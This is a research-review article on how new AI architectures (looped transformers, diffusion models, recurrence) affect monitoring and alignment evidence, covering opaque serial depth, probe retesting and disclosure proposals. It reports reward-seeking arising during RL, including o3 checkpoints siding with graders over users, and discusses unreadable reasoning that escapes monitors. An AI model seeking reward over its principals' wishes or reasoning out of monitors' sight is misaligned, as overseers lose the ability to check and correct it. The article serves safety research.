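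Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if training was varied enough.

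A simplified example with invented numbers shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a habit that earns reward in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.1, and reward-seeking, which earns reward in all of them, starts with a weight of one in a million. Each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that earned reward by 1.01. After 2,000 updates in a single environment, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the habit's weight is still 100,000 times that of reward-seeking. If the 2,000 updates are split evenly among ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit is reinforced by only 200 updates and its weight grows about sevenfold. Reward-seeking is reinforced by all 2,000, so its weight grows by a factor of about 440 million and ends up about 600 times that of any habit.

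Apollo Research presents its framework as an account of training pressures, not architecture. Architecture could still affect the outcome by changing the quantities assumed in such a calculation. The example above assumes that an update in one environment strengthens reward-seeking equally in all the others. If only half the effect carried over, reward-seeking would get the equivalent of 1,100 updates in each environment, and the local habit would remain about 13 times as strong. Design choices can change how much carries over. For example, looped transformers combined facts in new ways, while ordinary transformers of the same depth did not.

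How much training increases a trait also depends on how common the trait is at the start. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The simplest form of the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and relative reward. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. If training reweights answers in proportion to reward, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%. With the same rewards, a starting share of 1% rises only to about 1.5%, and a share of zero stays at zero.

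In a toy experiment with a small table of possible actions, the equation closely tracked how common a trait became, even though the trait did not itself affect the reward. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with reward and less common when it correlated negatively. A model can therefore acquire a trait that developers never meant to reward if the answers that earn reward already tend to show it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also treats the model's state before reinforcement learning as an important influence on the result. Pretraining and early fine-tuning both shape that state, so two architectures could diverge under identical rewards because they started with different tendencies.

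Evidence from a single training run of a large model supports the link between reinforcement learning and reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of that run, which included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. All four versions shared one architecture, so the result does not show how fast a model with a different architecture would develop the same tendency.

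Good behavior can generalize broadly too. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behavior well beyond the training scenarios. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated this result with GPT-OSS-20B, which also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve. Their experiment did not separate those explanations from differences in architecture.

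## Checks to run when an architecture changes

Most evidence about how trained models go wrong comes from ordinary transformers. A laboratory that adopts a different architecture needs to find out how much of that evidence still applies. The table lists five checks that would help, ordered from the fewest resources required to the most.

| Check | What it requires | Who has run or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
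| Calculate how long the model can compute without writing readable text | The design alone | Google DeepMind has run it, and the nonprofit Redwood Research wants companies to report it |
| Compare networks with random weights | Untrained networks | Follows from academic experiments |
| Train small networks on ambiguous data | About 80 small training runs for each pair of rules | Follows from academic experiments |
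| Retest probes and other monitoring tools | The new model and labeled examples | Google DeepMind has run part of it |
| Pretrain matched language models and repeat misalignment experiments | Two or more extra pretraining runs | Follows from academic experiments |

### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable points, measures how much room a model has for unread reasoning, not its simplicity bias. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate it by treating a model as a circuit of elementary operations. Adding two numbers, multiplying two numbers, or applying a function such as ReLU to a single number each counts as one step. Independent operations can run in parallel, so only the longest path between two readable points counts. A sum of n numbers takes log₂ n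 steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

A network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output takes nine steps. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes four, because it also adds four numbers, which takes two steps. The output layer also adds four numbers but has no ReLU, so it takes three.

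Strictly, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit in general, but any such circuit gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,370 + 8·log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 4,490 at the maximum length. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high, at 11,662. They also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds, whereas working one out by hand can take several hours per architecture. The program's bounds were about 28% higher than the ones they had worked out by hand.

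Changing the architecture can increase depth far more than making a model bigger does. The next table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Design | What the depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | Number of layers |
| Network with recurrent layers | Number of layers plus number of tokens |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors that people can't read | Number of layers times number of reasoning steps |
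| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between sessions | No limit from layers or text length |

These results depend on which points in the computation count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgment. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a Redwood Research paper, replaces most of that judgment with three conditions. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable output at the point in question. Developers must not have added outputs without a human-understandable meaning, such as vectors or invented tokens. They must also not have modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't violate these conditions, even if it makes the text hard to follow. A laboratory can therefore determine a model's depth before training, from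 the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Redwood's version of the depth is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. Sheffield and colleagues use Gemma3-1B as their worked example. It has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the approximation gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model is more than twice as high, partly because a single step in Redwood's circuits can be any function of two 32-bit numbers. Depths are therefore comparable only when the same method produced them.

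Looping can greatly increase the depth given by the formula. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 5,160. Doubling the size of the vectors raises this to 5,400, while running the layers ten times raises it to 51,600. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They consider even a doubling through looping significant, because it would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

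A large increase in depth is a reason to test whether people can still follow the model's reasoning, but it does not show that the model reasons in secret. Sheffield and colleagues note that the measure can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high score because of long chains of tiny calculations, which they regard as a flaw in their definition. A low score doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because the measure counts text as readable even when reinforcement learning has garbled it.

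Depth is also a very poor predictor of which rules a model will learn. Replacing ReLU with sine made random networks compute far more complex functions, even though depth stayed the same because each activation counts as one step. Looped and ordinary transformers of equal depth can also learn different rules.

#### The DiffusionGemma assessment

Google DeepMind has applied the measure to DiffusionGemma, a new kind of model that writes a block of tokens by starting from random ones and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on its current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it gives a high probability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose architecture it adapts.

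| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure is for all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the depth to about a third.

To find out which figure was more appropriate, the researchers restricted the vector at each position to its eight most probable tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. Neither restriction reduced performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above the 3% threshold were the final token, a similar one, or one that ended up nearby. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret, because the model was often nearly certain of one token and the other seven were more or less arbitrary.

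These results support the lower figure for DiffusionGemma. The researchers also adapted tests in which a monitor must infer facts about a model's behavior from what it writes, and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. They warn that this result depends on details of DiffusionGemma's design and training, and that a large amount of reinforcement learning could make such vectors much less readable.

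The case also shows a drawback of settling the depth before training. Redwood's conditions exclude blends of token vectors, so a strict reading would probably give DiffusionGemma the higher figure. A company that used the measure as a fixed limit might reject a design that later turns out to be readable. A company that used it to decide which designs need closer testing would have given DiffusionGemma the tests it actually received.

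### Comparing networks with random weights

A laboratory can measure part of an architecture's simplicity bias before training. It can draw several thousand sets of random weights for both the old and new architectures, then compare the functions the resulting networks compute. On seven-bit inputs, it can list every output and calculate each function's Lempel-Ziv complexity and average sensitivity. On longer inputs, it can change one token at a time and record how often the output changes.

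Each design should receive inputs in the encoding it will use, because changing the encoding can reverse which of two functions is simpler. The comparison should also cover several weight sizes, because some designs, such as tanh networks, look simple when their weights are small and become complex as the weights grow.

A large change in typical complexity, up or down, would be a reason for concern. A change in how particular functions rank by probability would matter more for safety arguments, but sampling can detect this only for common functions. Researchers need to sample about 3/P random networks to have a 95% chance of seeing a function with probability P at least once. Five-bit parity appeared in about 1 in 30,000 of the random LSTMs that Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled, so a 95% chance of seeing it would require about 90,000 networks. Anything as complicated as a language model's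 behavior is far too rare to find this way.

Similar results for the two designs would be only weakly reassuring, because training can change which rule a network learns without changing the random-weight prior, as the Muon experiments showed. The comparison is most useful for choosing what to test in trained networks. For example, if the new design is much more sensitive to single tokens, the next experiments should include rules that differ in sensitivity.

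### Training small networks on ambiguous data

The next check is to repeat the ambiguous-data experiments with the laboratory's own designs. Researchers train many small networks of each design with different random seeds, and count how many follow each of the two rules on new inputs.

The required number of seeds depends on how small a difference the laboratory wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of networks that follow the first rule under the old and new designs, and p̄ their average. The standard formula for the number of seeds per design is

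n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the designs do not differ, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a shift from 50% to 80%, the formula gives (1.322 + 0.539)² / 0.3² ≈ 38.5, so the laboratory needs 39 seeds per design. A common correction for small samples raises this to 45.

| Share following the rule under the new design, if it was 50% before | Seeds per design |
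|---|---|
| 60% | 388 |
| 70% | 93 |
| 80% | 39 |
| 90% | 20 |

Three seeds per design are too few to show that the two designs differ. Even if all three networks of the old design learned one rule and all three of the new design learned the other, a split this clean would occur by chance 10% of the time.

Testing a single pair of rules is not enough, because McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks lost their apparent preference for sentence structure when the task changed. But testing ten pairs at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Lowering the level to 0.5% for each pair corrects for this and raises the number of seeds needed from 39 to 66. The total is then 1,320 training runs, which is practical for networks that train in minutes.

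The laboratory should tune the training settings separately for each design. Weight decay pushed Li and colleagues' transformers towards different rules depending on how many layers they had, so using the same settings for every design could create a difference between designs or hide one. The laboratory should also compare only networks that have learned the training task equally well, and exclude those that keep switching between the rules.

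The most worrying result would be a consistent shift towards the unintended rule across several tasks, particularly if the shift were greater in larger networks. Finding no shift would be less informative, because the tasks are artificial and small networks don't understand their own training. A network's preference between two rules of grammar may not predict which of two goals a large model would learn. Using agents trained in games such as CoinRun would make the test more relevant to goals, though not to scheming.

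### Retesting probes and other monitoring tools

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of an AI reviewer and an investigative agent. If a new architecture made probes less accurate, the reviewer and the agent would have to catch more on their own.

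A laboratory cannot simply reuse the old model's probes on a new model, because the numbers in the two models' activations have different meanings. It has to train new probes and test them on labeled examples of good and bad behavior that were not used in training. It should then compare their rates of missed cases and false alarms with those of the old probes. To show with 95% confidence that a probe misses fewer than 5% of cases, the laboratory would need to test it on 59 independent examples of bad behavior without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

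Looped transformers need additional tests. Wu, Hu and Zhang found that the same block can perform different operations on different passes. A probe that works after the third pass may therefore fail after the sixth. If the number of passes varies between tokens, the laboratory has to test the probe at each number of passes it intends to use.

Other interpretability tools need retesting too. For example, Engels and colleagues checked whether a method for translating activations into tokens worked on the vectors in DiffusionGemma. They looked at how sensible the tokens were, and also tested whether the model could still do its work when the vectors carried nothing but those tokens.

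A clear loss of accuracy would be a reason to delay deployment until the laboratory has better tools or stronger safeguards. Good accuracy shows only that the tools work on the kinds of behavior in the examples. Researchers usually obtain examples of deception by instructing or training a model to deceive, and a model that became deceptive on its own might represent deception differently.

### Pretraining matched language models

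Small networks cannot show how a design affects a language model's values, so the laboratory has to pretrain one language model of each design on the same text with the same tokenizer, give both the same later training, and repeat known misalignment experiments on them. Emergent misalignment experiments are good candidates because they are simple and researchers have already run them on many transformers. Tests of reward-seeking at several stages of reinforcement learning would add evidence about the models' goals.

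Two models with the same number of weights can differ in ability, and the more capable one may misbehave more effectively. Matching the models by perplexity may not solve this, because looped models can be better at reasoning than ordinary ones with the same perplexity. Comparing the designs twice is safer, once with equal training compute and once with similar scores on the abilities that the misalignment test requires.

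The fine-tuning also has to affect both models to a similar extent, which may not have happened with Qwen3.8-27B in Domingues and colleagues' comparison. Adjusting all the weights of both models would avoid this problem. But in a looped transformer, each change to a weight takes effect on every pass, so the laboratory should also compare the models at several strengths of fine-tuning.

Pretraining is the main expense. It takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, this takes 100 chips about a week. Leading laboratories can easily afford several such runs, but most academic groups cannot.

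Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it does not replace repeating the pretraining. Suppose a laboratory pretrains one model of each of two designs and fine-tunes each model 40 times. It will learn precisely how those two models differ, but not whether the difference comes from the designs or from chance in pretraining. Three pretraining runs per design, with ten fine-tuning runs each, would be more informative despite fewer fine-tuning runs in total.

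The laboratory would have reason for concern if the new design misbehaved more at equal ability, spread bad behavior from narrow training data to more subjects, or developed reward-seeking earlier. If the two designs behaved alike, the laboratory could be more confident about applying earlier research to the new one, at least for the failures it tested. The result would provide little evidence about scheming, which requires a model capable enough to understand its training and plan around it.

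### Do small-model results transfer?

Every check that involves training extra models is limited because the laboratory will run it on models much smaller than the one it plans to build. Tay and colleagues found that the best architecture changed with scale, so a difference between two architectures might appear in small models but not in large ones, or only in large ones.

Running the same comparison at three or four network sizes would help. If a preference for the unintended rule shrinks steadily as the networks grow, the laboratory has some reason to expect it to be small in the final model. A preference that stays constant or grows deserves more attention. The laboratory can also test saved copies of the final model during training. This avoids extrapolating from smaller networks, but by then the laboratory has committed to the design.

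The cheap checks are better done early. Redwood Research points out that a company can stop work on a design for less money while it is still a prototype. Once a full-size model exists, the company has spent most of its budget and may have no ordinary model of similar ability to release instead.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders can run the first three checks on any published design, but leading companies keep their architectures secret. The public learned of GPT-6 Astra's reported recurrence from a press leak. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for three kinds of disclosure:

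- Regular, externally verified reports of opaque serial depth and of any communication between models in unreadable form.
- Evidence about how architecture and training affect monitoring, which outside experts would review about every six months and possibly whenever a new design greatly increases depth.
- A published policy on designs that allow more unread reasoning, including what evidence would justify using one.

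The proposal covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. To protect trade secrets, a company could report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. The outside verifier could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without having to see the design. Redwood accepts that companies would still reveal some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it.

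Depth reports would reveal little about simplicity bias, since depth does not show whether layers share weights. A company that wanted to keep its design secret could instead let an outside evaluator choose the ambiguous tasks. The company would then run the training itself and publish how many networks of each design followed each rule. This would reveal no more about the design than a depth report does, though nobody seems to have proposed it.

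Other proposals also focus on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers should use monitoring scores when choosing architectures, and might reject a change that adds a little capability but makes the reasoning much harder to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies publish four indicators, two on the quality of the written reasoning and two on how well monitors work. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

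A commenter on the forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is reasoning in vectors instead of words) argued that relying only on monitoring tests would overestimate safety, and that companies should also make commitments about architecture. The DiffusionGemma assessment supports using both, because depth alone gave two answers that differed by a factor of 26, and the tests helped decide between them.

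### Company reviews and the EU code

OpenAI has partly moved towards requiring evidence at each stage of a model's development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

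OpenAI describes its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass one safety review to move from research to staff use and another before public release. During training and again before release, OpenAI evaluates how easy the model is to monitor. It also tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work, before staff can use the model outside the isolated research systems.

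Reviews that examine the new model itself can catch some effects of a new architecture even if nobody was looking for them. Replayed tasks are less likely to reveal a change in how the model generalizes to unfamiliar situations. A matched comparison would also help reviewers tell whether the architecture or some other change in training caused a problem.

Company frameworks generally impose stricter safeguards as a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires them at two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases its scope on how California's transparency law defines frontier models and how the EU's AI Act defines models with systemic risk. Neither the capability levels nor these definitions determine whether test results from one architecture can count as evidence for another.

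The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) relaxes some requirements, such as evaluation by independent outside experts, for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. One condition is that the company knows of no difference, including in architecture, that could foreseeably increase the risk. Evidence can therefore carry over between architectures, but the company has to consider whether the change could make the model riskier.

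This condition is weakest where research is missing. No published study shows whether looping changes the values a model learns, so a company could truthfully say that it knows of no harmful difference. The code would be stronger if it required companies that make a major architecture change to run the comparison before relying on earlier evidence.

### Competition and shared limits

A company that rejects an efficient architecture because its reasoning is hard to read may fall behind a competitor that adopts it. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the overall disadvantage of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". The paper considers voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and which of these would work depends on the size of the tax.

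OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that it did not explain how it would define the limit. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or the evidence needed to pass.

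OpenAI also suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. This could work poorly across architectures. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, looped models solved more math problems than ordinary models with the same perplexity. If that pattern holds in much larger models, a looped model would be better at reasoning than an ordinary one by the time it reached a threshold based mainly on perplexity and the same check applied.
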